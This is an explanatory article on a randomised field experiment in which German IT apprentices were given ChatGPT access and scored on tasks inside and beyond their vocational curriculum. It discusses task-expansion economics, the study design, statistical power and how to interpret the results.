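# Generative AI and the range of tasks early-career workers can do: the field experiment with 673 German IT apprentices

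## What does task expansion mean, and why study it among German apprentices?

Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT that writes text or code on request. Most research on AI at work has measured how much better or faster people do the job they already have. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, a paper released in October 2026, Brosch, Langer and colleagues asked whether AI also lets people at the start of their careers succeed at work they never trained for. They randomly gave some of 673 final-year German IT apprentices access to ChatGPT and set all of them tasks inside and beyond their curriculum. On the tasks beyond it, apprentices with AI scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher than those without AI or internet.

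The paper has six authors. Hanna Brosch works at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, Philipp Lergetporer at the Technical University of Munich, and Christina Langer at the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Sandra Müller, Harald Pfeifer and Nele Tschöpe work at Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB), and Pfeifer also has a post at Maastricht University.

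In November 2024, Pfeifer, Dörpinghaus and colleagues (2024) proposed in a project plan, *The Future of Apprenticeships*, to find out whether AI could bring apprentices up to the level of highly qualified programmers. The finished paper makes the narrower claim that AI helps apprentices do better on tasks taken from an engineer's line of work, not that they match engineers. The team filed its plan for the trial, *New Technologies and Productivity* (Brosch and colleagues, 2025), in the American Economic Association's public registry on October 2, 2025, four days before the trial's start date. Filing first commits researchers to their main outcomes before they see any data. The paper is on the Stanford lab's website and is also Discussion Paper 18999 of IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn. The team also wrote an article in German for ifo, and BIBB announced the results in a press release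 on November 12, 2026.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The term "task expansion" comes from a newer economic approach that treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A task is a piece of work that produces something, such as a configured router, a working function or an answered support ticket, and a skill is what a worker brings to it. Firms decide which worker or machine does each task. Older models treated skilled and unskilled labour as two inputs to production, and technology made one or the other more productive.

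Acemoglu and Autor, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, built a widely used version of this model. Picture every task in the economy on a line from the simplest to the most complex, and three groups of workers with low, middle and high skills. The more skilled groups have a growing advantage as tasks get harder. Each task goes to the group that can do it most cheaply, so the line falls into three stretches. The boundary between middle-skilled and high-skilled work lies at the task *i* where the two cost the same:

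*w*(middle) / *a*(middle, *i*) = *w*(high) / *a*(high, *i*)

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *a* is how much of the task a worker gets done in an hour. The middle-skilled worker is cheaper than the high-skilled worker below the boundary and more expensive above it.

Suppose a network engineer costs a firm €60 an hour and a technician €30, and a task takes the engineer two hours and the technician six. The task costs €120 if the engineer does it and €180 if the technician does, so the firm gives it to the engineer. If AI cuts the technician's time to three hours, the technician can do it for €90 and gets the task instead. But if AI also cuts the engineer's time to one hour, the engineer can do it for €60 and keeps it. The experiment with the apprentices bears on whether a worker can do a task, which is a separate matter from whether a firm will assign it to that worker.

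AI can change such a bundle in at least three ways, the first of which is to take over a task. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) point out in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* that what language models can do in software development overlaps with tasks that firms commonly give to junior staff. For instance, a team that used to have its newest developer write routine test code may now have a model write it, which removes the task from the newcomer's job.

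AI can also make workers better at a task that is already part of their occupation, which Brosch and colleagues call task deepening. For example, an apprentice developer may score higher on an exam-level problem with access to ChatGPT. *Tasks at work*, a review of this literature by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), compares this to a better drill, which makes workers more productive only at drilling.

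Task expansion means that a worker becomes able to successfully do a task that is outside their training and used to require someone more skilled. An example would be an apprentice who, with ChatGPT's help, produces a sound plan for moving a company's systems to the cloud. BIBB's November press release, *KI erweitert das Aufgabenspektrum angehender IT-Fachkräfte*, lists cloud migration and developing algorithms that forecast purchases as examples of the advanced work in the experiment.

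Task expansion involves tasks that already exist in the economy but are new to the worker, as cloud migration is to an apprentice. It differs from the "new tasks" that Acemoglu and colleagues write about, which did not exist before, such as the technical work that computer-assisted design made possible. It is closer to what Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call simplification. In their model, a worker's output on a task is the product of the time spent, a general productivity term, and a term for how well the worker's skills match what the task requires. Ordinary improvements raise the general term for everybody. Automation lets capital do the task. Simplification lowers the skill requirement, so it most helps people whose skills fell short of it.

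It is useful to separate these changes to workers' tasks because they can push wages in opposite directions. For the United States between 1980 and 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a group of workers who lost 10% of their tasks to automation saw their wages fall by 12% relative to other groups, while a 10% increase in new tasks was associated with a relative rise of 8.5%. Making workers better at their existing tasks can also lower their pay if customers do not want much more of the output. Task expansion may open better work to people without degrees, as the economist David Autor has argued. But according to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), when technology removes the hardest parts of an occupation, more people can do the remaining work, and their entry tends to lower its wages.

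Task bundles already seem to be shifting in the kind of job the apprentices are about to enter. In *Generative AI and Task Recomposition in Entry-Level IT Work*, Zisler and Backes-Gellner (2026) surveyed entry-level IT workers with migration backgrounds. They asked how the time spent on each task had changed and how much of that change the workers attributed to AI. The workers reported spending more time on the tasks they said AI had changed, and their jobs had shifted toward more complex core tasks. This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on workers' own estimates of their time. It doesn't show whether they could have done the complex work without AI, or whether they did it well with AI. Finding that out requires giving similar people the same task, some with AI and some without, and grading their answers.

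Deepening and expansion are also hard to tell apart because both may involve the same help from the same software. They differ only in whether the task belongs to the worker's training, so a study of expansion is only as good as its account of where that training stops.

### The German apprenticeship as a measuring line

Germany's apprenticeship system is the main reason for studying task expansion there. Apprentices learn an occupation in a dual system, partly by working in a firm and partly in a vocational school. *KI in der Ausbildung* (2026), a short report from the German Economic Institute (IW) in Cologne, also names the training firm and the vocational school as the main places where apprentices build their skills. Those who pass the final exams hold a full vocational qualification without having gone to university, and economists call such workers middle-skilled.

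According to Brosch and colleagues, about 60% of the German workforce has an apprenticeship qualification. BIBB's *Auswirkungen von KI am Arbeitsplatz* (2026) summarises a representative 2024 survey of around 9,800 employees, in which 58% of those with a vocational qualification used some kind of AI at work. The figure was just under a third for employees with no qualification and almost 80% for those with a degree or an advanced vocational title such as master craftsman.

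Apprentices in the same occupation follow the same curriculum and take the same exams across Germany. Researchers can therefore check a task against the curriculum to see whether an apprentice should know it by the end of the training. In a country without such a system, one junior programmer might have a computer science degree and another might be self-taught. A task could be routine for one and unfamiliar to the other, and no document would define what "beyond their training" means for both.

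Each apprentice in the experiment got one within-curriculum task, set at final-exam level, and two beyond-curriculum tasks, modelled on the work of an entry-level software or network engineer. A higher score on the within-curriculum task counts as deepening, while a higher score on the other two is the evidence for expansion.

An apprentice may know more than the curriculum covers, because much of a dual apprenticeship takes place in a firm with its own customers and methods. An apprentice whose employer moves clients to the cloud every month may have watched a migration or two, even if the curriculum doesn't cover it. Random assignment spreads such apprentices across both groups, so they shouldn't bias the comparison, but they make it less clear which tasks are new to an apprentice. Aware of this, Brosch and colleagues also had vocational-school teachers review the tasks, asked the apprentices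 how relevant the tasks were to them, and looked at how apprentices without AI performed.

Another reason to study final-year apprentices is that they are close to entering the labour market as fully qualified workers. They have therefore covered most of the curriculum, but they have had little time to learn an engineer's work on the job.

### Two IT occupations

The participants were training as IT specialists (*Fachinformatiker*) in one of two branches, which Brosch and colleagues describe as Germany's two largest IT apprenticeships. Specialists in application development write and adapt software, while those in system integration set up and maintain an organisation's networks, servers and other systems. The registered plan from 2025 also included clerks in digitalization management, but the paper covers only the two IT branches.

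Sources differ slightly on the level of the advanced tasks. BIBB places some of them at university level. The Stanford lab's project page compares them to problems for a software engineer or an IT infrastructure architect, and architects are usually senior. The paper itself describes early-career engineering work, which is a more modest description and a safer one to use when reading the results.

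IT suits a study of task expansion because the work happens mostly on a computer, so apprentices can do a realistic piece of it in a classroom and researchers can mark what they hand in. Human skill also keeps some role, because people still have to read, understand and supervise the code that AI produces. But Brosch and colleagues note that IT is among the fields where AI raises productivity most readily. Task expansion should therefore be at least as likely in IT as anywhere else, and a good result among IT apprentices is weak evidence about apprentice electricians or nurses, much of whose work a chatbot cannot do.

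### How to read the headline number

According to the plan that Brosch and colleagues registered, each apprentice was randomly assigned, with even odds, to the AI group or to a control group that had neither AI nor internet. Simply comparing apprentices who like using ChatGPT with those who don't would be less informative, because the keen users might already be better programmers, more ambitious or more comfortable at a keyboard, and any of these could raise their scores. With several hundred people, random assignment makes the two groups much alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure, so a clear gap in their later scores must come from the difference in working conditions.

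That gap is the treatment effect:

treatment effect = average score of the AI group − average score of the control group

An apprentice can't do the same task at the same moment both with and without AI, so the experiment uses a control group to estimate how apprentices with ChatGPT would have done without it. The result is an average, so some apprentices may have gained a great deal and others nothing. It measures the effect of having *access* to ChatGPT, regardless of how much each apprentice used it.

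Each score is the percentage of a task's available points that an apprentice earned, and differences between scores are given in percentage points. If the control group averaged 30% and the AI group 60%, the effect would be 30 percentage points, which is a 100 percent increase. The same 30 points added to a starting score of 60% would be a 50 percent increase. An effect of "26 to 31 percentage points" means 26 to 31 more points out of every 100 available, and it isn't possible to tell from that figure alone whether the apprentices' final answers were good or only less bad.

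Even random assignment will sometimes put a few more strong apprentices in one group. Researchers estimate how large a gap chance alone could plausibly produce, and call a result statistically significant when the observed gap is larger than that. When a gap is not significant, there may be no effect, or the effect may be too small to detect with a sample of this size.

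## How was the experiment run?

Brosch and colleagues ran the experiment with 673 apprentices during school hours at twelve vocational schools in six German states. They scheduled it for October to December 2025, when the apprentices were in their third and last year and close to their final exams.

The team recruited the apprentices without mentioning AI. In the letter to schools, BIBB's *Einladung zur Teilnahme an einer wissenschaftlichen Studie für Auszubildende im IT-Bereich* (2025), they called it a study of "digital technologies". In a flyer for the apprentices, BIBB's *Teste dein Können!* ("Test your skills!"), they offered practice on tasks in the style of the final exam. This wording gave fans of ChatGPT no particular reason to sign up, though it may have attracted apprentices who were more diligent than their classmates or more nervous about the exam. That wouldn't bias the comparison,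 because the volunteers were assigned to the two groups at random, but the result may not hold for all IT apprentices.

Under BIBB's consent form (*Datenschutzrechtliche Einwilligungserklärung*), participants had to be adults and could stop at any time. The age rule can't have excluded many people, because even someone who starts an apprenticeship at 16 is 18 or 19 in the third year.

### One apprentice's session

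*New Technologies and Productivity*, the plan registered in October 2025, describes the session step by step. Apprentices who agree to take part draw lots for a numbered laptop, which places them in either the AI group or the control group. The two groups sit in separate rooms if the school has the space. Apprentices tick a box to consent, then spend five minutes answering questions about themselves, including their age and school-leaving certificate. Next, they all do the same ten-minute baseline task without AI.

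Apprentices in the AI group learned only after the baseline task that they would have ChatGPT. Had they known earlier, they might have put less effort into the baseline task, and their scores would then have been a poor measure of their ability.

Next, each apprentice does three 20-minute tasks, one within the curriculum and two beyond it. Apprentices in the AI group get a laptop already logged in to ChatGPT, though the registered steps don't include a lesson on using it. Those in the control group have no access to the internet or any AI tool. The tasks come in random order, because if everyone did the hardest one last, a low score on it might only mean that people were tired by then.

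After each of the four tasks, the apprentices answered questions about what they thought of the task and how well they understood it. The session ended with a ten-minute questionnaire. They could also leave their contact details for a later survey, which Pfeifer and colleagues had hoped to use to follow them into the labour market.

The timed parts add up to 85 minutes of a session planned for about 90. A score measures what someone can do in 20 minutes. This tight limit probably favours the AI group, because ChatGPT can draft an answer in seconds. With more time, apprentices without AI might have caught up somewhat.

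### The tasks and the records

Each branch had three tasks of its own, six in all, plus the shared baseline task. BIBB gives two examples of the four beyond-curriculum tasks, the purchase forecast and the cloud migration. The forecasting task fits application development and involves an algorithm that uses data on customers' past behavior to predict what they will buy. The cloud task fits system integration. In a cloud migration, a company moves its programs and data from its own servers to computers it rents over the internet, and someone has to work out what to move, in what order, and how to keep the business running meanwhile. Real projects of either kind take far longer than 20 minutes, so the apprentices can only have done a small or simplified piece of one.

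The letter to schools said all four tasks were modelled on the final exam, which is true of the within-curriculum task but not of the two advanced ones. An apprentice who came for exam practice may not have tried very hard at a task that no examiner would set. A poor score also had no consequences for her, since BIBB stored the answers under a code instead of her name. Low effort matters most in the control group, where apprentices had no help with an unfamiliar problem and could leave it blank. Brosch and colleagues acknowledge that their averages partly reflect whether apprentices attempted a task at all.

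The main outcome is the productivity score. The researchers also recorded the comprehension score, based on four questions that both groups answered without AI, and asked participants about their frustration and enjoyment. In the background, they collected the time each person spent on each task, the browser histories and the ChatGPT conversations. The conversations show how each member of the AI group used ChatGPT, such as whether they pasted in the whole task or only asked about a single step.

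### Why randomise individuals within schools?

The team could have given ChatGPT to some whole classes and not to others. That would have been simpler to organise but much less informative, because classmates share teachers and lessons and their scores tend to be alike. A twentieth apprentice from the same class adds less information than one from somewhere else. When researchers assign whole classes, they have to divide their sample size by roughly this factor:

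1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people in a class and *ρ* is how alike classmates are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). In classes of 20 with a *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 673 apprentices would provide about as much information as 232 independent ones. Randomizing each apprentice individually avoids this loss.

Every school also has apprentices in both groups, so the researchers can compare apprentices within the same school. Suppose two schools have 50 apprentices each, and AI adds 30 points in both. In the stronger school, apprentices average 40% without AI and 70% with it. In the weaker one, they average 20% and 50%. By chance, 30 apprentices in the stronger school get AI and 20 in the weaker school do. If the researchers pool everyone, the AI group averages 62% and the control group 28%, a gap of 34 points. Four of those points come from the AI group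 having more people from the stronger school. Comparing apprentices only with others at their own school gives the correct answer of 30.

The drawback is that an apprentice without AI might sit near one who has it and copy from their screen, which would raise the control group's scores and make the reported effect too small. Separate rooms prevent this, but the registered plan called for them only where a school had enough space. Pfeifer and colleagues chose individual assignment partly because they expected such spillovers if whole groups received the same treatment, but mixing the groups in one class seems at least as likely to create them.

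The baseline task gives the researchers a measure of each person's ability before AI came in. They can use it to check whether the lot happened to put stronger apprentices in one group, and to correct for it if so. A standard equation for a design like this one is:

*score* = *constant* + *effect* × *AI access* + *b* × *baseline score* + *school* + *error*

*AI access* is 1 for an apprentice in the AI group and 0 for one in the control group, so the equation adds the *effect*, meaning the treatment effect, only for the AI group. The *constant* is the expected score of a control-group apprentice at the reference school who got zero on the baseline task. The number *b* is how many more points an apprentice is expected to score on the main task for each extra point on the baseline task. *School* is an amount that the equation adds or subtracts for everyone at the same school. *Error* covers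 everything else, such as a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess.

For instance, suppose the constant is 10, *b* is 0.5 and a school adds 5 points (all values here are invented). An apprentice there with a baseline score of 40 would be expected to score 10 + 0.5 × 40 + 5 = 35 points without AI. If the effect is 30, the expected score with AI is 65. Because assignment was random, the estimated effect would be right on average even without the baseline score. Including it makes the estimate more precise by removing some of the noise from differences in ability.

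### What changed between the registration and the paper

The paper matches much of the trial's registered plan. The team registered comprehension and task experience as the main outcomes, and AI literacy and education as the main ways of splitting the sample. The paper covers all of these, but it differs from the plan in four ways.

| | Registered, October 2025 | Paper, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
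| Apprentices | 800 | 673 |
| Occupations | Application development, system integration, digitalization management | Application development, system integration |
| Measure of productivity | Completion time and correctness | Share of points achieved |
| AI tool | ChatGPT Plus with GPT-4o and GPT-5 | ChatGPT Pro |

The sample of 673 is 16% smaller than the planned 800. Part of the shortfall may be the clerks in digitalization management, who were counted in the 800. If the missing apprentices never took part, the result is slightly less precise but no more biased. It would be more serious if apprentices had left after being randomly assigned to a group. If the weakest apprentices in the control group had left, the rest of that group would be better than average and the measured effect of AI would be too small; it would be too large if the weakest had left the AI group instead. To judge this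 risk, readers need to know how many apprentices in each group were assigned but are missing from the analysis.

The clerks were still part of the project when BIBB wrote the invitation and consent form. The paper limits its finding to the two technical branches, so leaving the clerks out would be a problem only if the researchers dropped them because of their scores. Settling this would require the number of clerks who took part and their results, if there are any.

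Completion time is the most interesting of the four. The team registered it as one of two measures of productivity, the other being correctness. In the paper, productivity means points, and none of the four main findings that Brosch and colleagues list is about time. Economists usually define productivity as output per hour, so a reader might expect to learn whether apprentices with AI were also faster. There is a good argument for using points instead, because an apprentice who finishes in four minutes may be very good or may have given up. Everyone also had the same 20 minutes, so the score is already a kind of output per unit of time. But when researchers register two measures and emphasise one, readers have reason to ask whether they picked the one that looked better. That choice can't plausibly explain an effect as large as 26 to 31 points, but it does leave open whether AI saves time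 on such tasks, which an employer would want to know.

The change from ChatGPT Plus to ChatGPT Pro affects which tools the result applies to, but not the fairness of the comparison. Pro is OpenAI's more expensive subscription, with higher usage limits and access to stronger models. An apprentice with a free account might have gained less. Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to know which models the apprentices used, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ a good deal.

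The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can compare the paper with the registered list of outcomes but not with the planned calculations.

### How small an effect could the trial detect?

Before running a trial, researchers usually work out the smallest effect it could reliably find. The team left that field blank in the public registration, but a rough figure is easy to calculate. For two equal groups of *n* people each, it is:

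smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The term √(2/*n*) is the typical gap, in standard deviations, that chance alone produces between two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 comes from the usual rule for calling a result significant, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 adds the margin needed for an 80% chance of finding an effect of this size if it exists.

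With the planned 400 people per group, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect would have been about 0.20 standard deviations. With 673 people in two equal groups, it is about 0.22, so the smaller sample made the experiment only slightly less sensitive. If baseline scores explain a quarter of the variation between apprentices, adjusting for them lowers this to about 0.19.

Converting this to points requires the standard deviation of the scores. For scores between 0 and 100, the standard deviation can't be more than 50, and it reaches 50 only when half the people score 0 and the other half 100. The smallest detectable effect is therefore at most 11 percentage points, and about half that if the standard deviation is a more ordinary 25. The reported gains of 26 to 31 points on the advanced tasks are far above both numbers.

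The sample is less suited to comparing groups of apprentices. If the researchers split the apprentices into two equal halves, say by AI literacy, and compared their gains, the smallest detectable difference would double to about 0.43 standard deviations, because each half has half as many people and both estimates contain noise. The researchers could easily miss a moderate difference between two kinds of apprentice. They were also looking for a possible loss in comprehension, but a drop of a tenth of a standard deviation would probably not be statistically significant.

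### A control group without internet

The main objection to the design is that the control group had no internet. An apprentice in the AI group could ask ChatGPT how a forecasting method works, while one in the control group couldn't look it up anywhere. The measured effect therefore combines help from AI with access to information. Almost everyone in an IT job uses a search engine, manuals and forums. If a network technician can get halfway to a decent migration plan by reading a cloud provider's guides, then half of the effect attributed to AI was available before ChatGPT existed.

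In November 2024, Pfeifer and colleagues planned to avoid this problem by letting the control group use the internet for research, but not generative AI. By the time they registered the experiment, they had removed the control group's internet access as well.

Brosch and colleagues reply in a footnote that apprentices sit their vocational exams under the same conditions. The experiment thus compares apprentices' performance with AI to the unaided performance that German examiners use to certify competence. This is a reasonable answer for the within-curriculum task, because that task is set at exam level and the control group's score shows roughly what the exam would.

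The reply is weaker for the two advanced tasks, which are the basis for the claim about task expansion. Apprentices aren't examined on these tasks, so there is no official standard for the control group to match. The natural comparison is with a newly qualified technician doing such a task at work with the internet but without AI. The experiment supports the claim that apprentices with ChatGPT do much better than apprentices working from memory. It doesn't show how much better they do than apprentices with a browser, though that difference is probably smaller.

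Other experiments suggest that the number wouldn't shrink to zero. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group data science tasks outside their skills. One group got ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in it. The control group got 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and in other public resources. The consultants with ChatGPT did better by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. The scale is set by the average performance of professional data scientists, so these points can't be converted into the apprentices' scores. The consultants also had university degrees and 90 minutes per task. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject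 with either a language model or traditional study resources. Those with the model did better on average, though some gained much more than others.

A third group with internet access but no AI would have separated the effect of AI from that of the internet, with a modest loss of precision. Splitting the 673 apprentices three ways would have left about 224 in each group and raised the smallest detectable effect between any two groups from 0.22 to 0.26 standard deviations. Keeping AI out of the third group would have been harder, because search engines now often show an AI-written answer above their results. The researchers would have had to block those answers or give the apprentices a fixed library of manuals and forum posts.

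## How much did scores rise with AI?

Apprentices with ChatGPT scored far higher than the control group on all three main tasks. Brosch and colleagues found a gain of 44 percentage points on the within-curriculum task and 26 to 31 points on the two beyond-curriculum tasks. AI therefore helped most with the kind of work the apprentices had spent more than two years learning.

Chance can't plausibly explain gains this large, since the trial could reliably detect an effect of 11 points even with the widest possible spread of scores. Chance is also unlikely to explain the 13-point difference between the gain on the within-curriculum task and the larger of the two gains on tasks beyond the curriculum.

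The same ranking is less certain to appear with other tasks. Each branch had only one within-curriculum task, which took 20 minutes and can have covered only a small part of what the final exam covers. With a different exam problem, the gain might have been 30 points or 55. Reducing this uncertainty would require testing more tasks, not more apprentices. The finding that AI raised scores on every task is therefore more certain than the finding that it raised them most inside the curriculum.

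### What "roughly doubling" implies about unaided scores

Brosch and colleagues describe the gains as roughly doubling performance, which makes it possible to estimate how well apprentices did without AI. If AI multiplies a score by some factor, then:

unaided score = gain / (factor − 1)

Gains of 26, 31 and 44 points average about 34. If AI exactly doubled scores, apprentices without it earned about 34% of the points and those with it about 67%. The factor of two is approximate, and a factor between 1.8 and 2.2 would put the average without AI between 28% and 42%.

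That is a low score for people close to their final exams, even allowing for the two tasks outside their training. On the within-curriculum task, the control group averaged at most 56%, since the gain was 44 points and the maximum score was 100%. The apprentices had several reasons to do worse than in a real exam. They had probably not finished revising, they had only 20 minutes, and nothing depended on the result. Most were also used to having AI at hand. BIBB reports that 84% of the apprentices in the study said they used it at vocational school and 77% in their training firm.

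AI must have multiplied scores by different amounts on different tasks, probably by well over two on the tasks that apprentices found hardest and by less than two on some of the others. Brosch and colleagues found that the gains tended to be larger on tasks where apprentices without AI did worse. If AI had exactly doubled scores on every task, the unaided scores would equal the gains, at 26%, 31% and 44%, and the gains would have been largest where apprentices already did best.

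A doubling is large compared with the productivity gains of around 20 to 60 percent found in most controlled trials of AI at work. The difference is partly due to the low starting point, since the same gain in points is a larger percentage of a smaller score. AI also reduced the number of apprentices who handed in nothing, and their zeros count toward the average.

### More answers and better answers

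AI can raise the average score by getting more apprentices to hand in an answer, or by improving the answers they hand in. Because a blank earns no points, the two combine in a simple way:

average score = share submitting × average score of submitters

Brosch and colleagues found that AI made apprentices more likely to submit a substantive answer. This effect was largest on the task in each branch where the control group scored lowest. Among apprentices who submitted a substantive answer, those with AI scored higher on all three tasks.

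Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose 60% of the control group submit an answer and average 50 points, while 90% of the AI group submit one and average 70. The averages for the whole groups are:

without AI: 0.6 × 50 = 30

with AI: 0.9 × 70 = 63

The gain is 33 points. If the extra 30% of apprentices had handed in answers of the old quality, they would have added 0.3 × 50 = 15 points. Raising the quality of all answers by 20 points adds the other 0.9 × 20 = 18 points.

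However, the split depends on the order of the calculation. If quality rises first, it rises for only 60% of the group and adds 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The extra apprentices' answers are then worth 70 points and add 0.3 × 70 = 21. The total is still 33, but now most of it comes from more attempts. Six of the points require both changes, and neither calculation is more correct. Anyone reporting the share of the gain from more attempts should therefore state the order used.

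It matters to an employer whether a technician now produces usable first drafts for problems they used to leave alone, or good drafts where they used to produce mediocre ones. Brosch and colleagues suggest that AI may encourage apprentices to take on challenging tasks they would otherwise avoid. That is plausible, but ChatGPT also makes it much easier to hand in an answer. An apprentice can paste in the task and copy out the reply, submitting something substantive without taking on much of a challenge. Apprentices without AI may have left a task blank because they gave up after three minutes or because they were still working when the 20 minutes ran out. The researchers recorded times and chat histories, which could help distinguish these cases.

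Submissions rose most on the tasks with the lowest unaided scores, partly because blanks count as zero. A task that many people skip therefore has a low average score, and it also has more room for submissions to rise. If 95% of the control group attempt a task, AI can raise that share by at most 5 percentage points.

### Why comparing only the submitters can mislead

Random assignment made the AI group and the control group alike at the start, but not the apprentices in each group who submitted an answer, because AI affected who submitted. In the invented example, the control group's submitters are the 60% who could or would answer without help. The AI group's submitters include the same sort of people plus another 30% who would have left the page blank without AI. The 20-point gap between 50 and 70 therefore comes from comparing two different mixes of apprentices.

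Researchers can calculate how wrong that gap could be if they assume that AI never stops someone from submitting an answer they would have written anyway. Suppose a third of the AI group's submitters scored 50 points, a third scored 70 and a third scored 90. Two of these thirds would have answered without AI, but the researchers can't tell which two. If they are the lower two, they average 60 with AI and gained 10 points over the control group's 50. If they are the upper two, they average 80 and gained 30.

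The rest of the 33-point gain comes from the apprentices who answered only because they had AI. They contribute 0.3 × 90 = 27 points in the first case and 0.3 × 50 = 15 in the second. So even with all these numbers known, their share of the total gain could be anywhere from just under half to more than four fifths.

The second case seems more likely if the apprentices who leave tasks blank are the weaker ones and still give weaker answers with AI. The simple comparison would then understate how much AI improved the work of those who would have answered without it. But if ChatGPT produces most of the answer, a weak apprentice may hand in much the same answer as a strong one, and the simple comparison would be about right.

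None of this affects the main gains of 26 to 44 points, which compare everyone who had access to AI with everyone who didn't, including blank answers. They are sound estimates of how much access to AI raised the average score.

### Are the tasks beyond the curriculum also harder?

Gains from AI tended to be larger on tasks where apprentices scored lower without it, yet the largest gain was on the task they had trained for. These findings are hard to reconcile, because one would expect apprentices to do best on that task without help and so to gain least from AI.

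The within-curriculum task did not have the smallest gain overall. It would have if apprentices in both branches had scored highest on it without AI and lower unaided scores always went with larger gains. So either apprentices in at least one branch scored higher unaided on an engineer's task than on their own exam-level task, or the within-curriculum task is an exception to the pattern.

The first explanation is possible because the pattern can hold separately among developers and system integrators. The table's invented scores for two branches of equal size, A and B, fit the main published results.

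| Task | Branch A: unaided score | Branch A: gain | Branch B: unaided score | Branch B: gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within curriculum | 20 | 58 | 32 | 30 | 44 |
| Beyond curriculum, first | 35 | 27 | 25 | 35 | 31 |
| Beyond curriculum, second | 30 | 32 | 50 | 20 | 26 |

In each branch, the lower the unaided score, the larger the gain. The average gains match those in the experiment, and AI roughly doubles the overall average, from 32 to 66. But in branch A the exam-level task is the hardest of the three, and in branch B it is harder than one of the two advanced tasks.

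This could happen with real tasks too. Someone who has never studied cloud migration may still think of backing up the data, testing the new system and switching over at night, and a marking scheme might give points for each of these. An exam problem in programming, though the topic is familiar, may need a specific technique that an apprentice either remembers or doesn't.

Brosch and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least partly. They link the large gain on the within-curriculum task to earlier evidence that AI is especially productive when used by people who know the field. Apprentices who have learned the material can ask more precise questions, notice when a reply doesn't fit the task and fix it, but on an engineer's task they may have to accept whatever ChatGPT writes.

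ChatGPT may also be better at exam problems, which tend to be short, self-contained and clearly solvable. If so, the apprentices' knowledge may not have mattered much. One could test this by giving ChatGPT each task without an apprentice and marking its answers on the same scale. Wiles and colleagues limited this problem in their trial with consultants by choosing tasks that ChatGPT could not solve on its own.

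The quality of ChatGPT's own answers could also explain why gains were larger on tasks where unaided scores were lower. If apprentices with AI score about 65% on every task, the gain is 65 minus the unaided score, which is 45 points where the control group scores 20% and 15 points where it scores 50%. The pattern would then mostly reflect what apprentices can't do alone, and would be little evidence that AI is particularly suited to difficult work. Brosch and colleagues point out that the pattern resembles earlier findings that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. But their pattern is across tasks, and it could arise even if every apprentice gained the same amount.

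The team has described its tasks by both difficulty and distance from the curriculum. *New Technologies and Productivity*, the registered plan, lists one "medium-skilled" and two "high-skilled" tasks. On their project page, Brosch and colleagues call the tasks outside the curriculum "more advanced" and ask how the effect of AI varies with difficulty. The paper mainly distinguishes tasks by whether they are part of the apprentices' formal training.

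The teachers' reviews of the tasks are best suited to showing whether a task is in the curriculum, while the control group's scores show how hard it is for apprentices working alone. The researchers also looked at how performance was related to schooling before the apprenticeship. If apprentices with more schooling have a bigger lead on the advanced tasks, those tasks probably draw on knowledge that the apprenticeship doesn't teach.

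Brosch and colleagues cite the control group's scores as part of the evidence that their tasks progress as intended. This suggests that apprentices generally found the advanced tasks harder, which makes the exception more likely than a complete reversal. The figure to check is the control group's average on each task, separately for the two branches. If apprentices without AI did about as well on an engineer's task as on the exam-level one, the gain from AI on the engineer's task would show that AI helps with unfamiliar work, but not with more demanding work. Task expansion in the sense that matters for jobs requires both, because it concerns tasks that used to require someone more skilled.

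### Frustration and enjoyment

Brosch and colleagues found that apprentices with AI also enjoyed the tasks more and were less frustrated by them. Like the differences in scores, these differences tended to be larger where performance without AI was lower.

The control group's situation probably explains part of the difference. These apprentices spent 40 minutes on problems that no one had taught them to solve, and they could not look anything up. Where the two groups shared a room, they may also have noticed that their classmates had ChatGPT. Apprentices with ordinary internet access might have been much less frustrated. Each apprentice used ChatGPT for an hour at most, so some of the enjoyment could come from the novelty of using it on exam-style work, which would wear off.

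Frustration may in turn have lowered the control group's scores on later tasks, since an apprentice who has just failed at one task may put less effort into the next. That would make the effect of AI look larger. The random order of the tasks makes it possible to check this, because each task came first for about a third of the apprentices, before the others could discourage them. If the gain from AI on a task is about as large among those apprentices as among the rest, accumulated frustration can't explain much of it.

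## Does a higher score show that AI widened what apprentices can do?

Brosch and colleagues argue that AI expanded the set of tasks IT apprentices can do, because apprentices scored much higher with ChatGPT on the two advanced tasks, which lie outside their training. They call this "direct evidence" of task expansion. There is good evidence that the tasks lie outside the training, but much less on whether the apprentices did them successfully or how much of the work was theirs.

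### Are the tasks really beyond the training?

The case that a higher score shows AI widened what apprentices can do rests on four checks by Brosch and colleagues: teachers' reviews of the tasks, apprentices' ratings of their relevance, the control group's scores and the link with earlier schooling.

Teachers know where the curriculum stops, but they are less able to judge what a software firm would give an engineer in the first month. An apprentice may give a task a low relevance rating because it belongs to a more senior job, or because the apprentice had just failed at it and was annoyed. If apprentices with more schooling have a bigger lead on the advanced tasks, this may just be because the instructions were long and better readers got through them faster.

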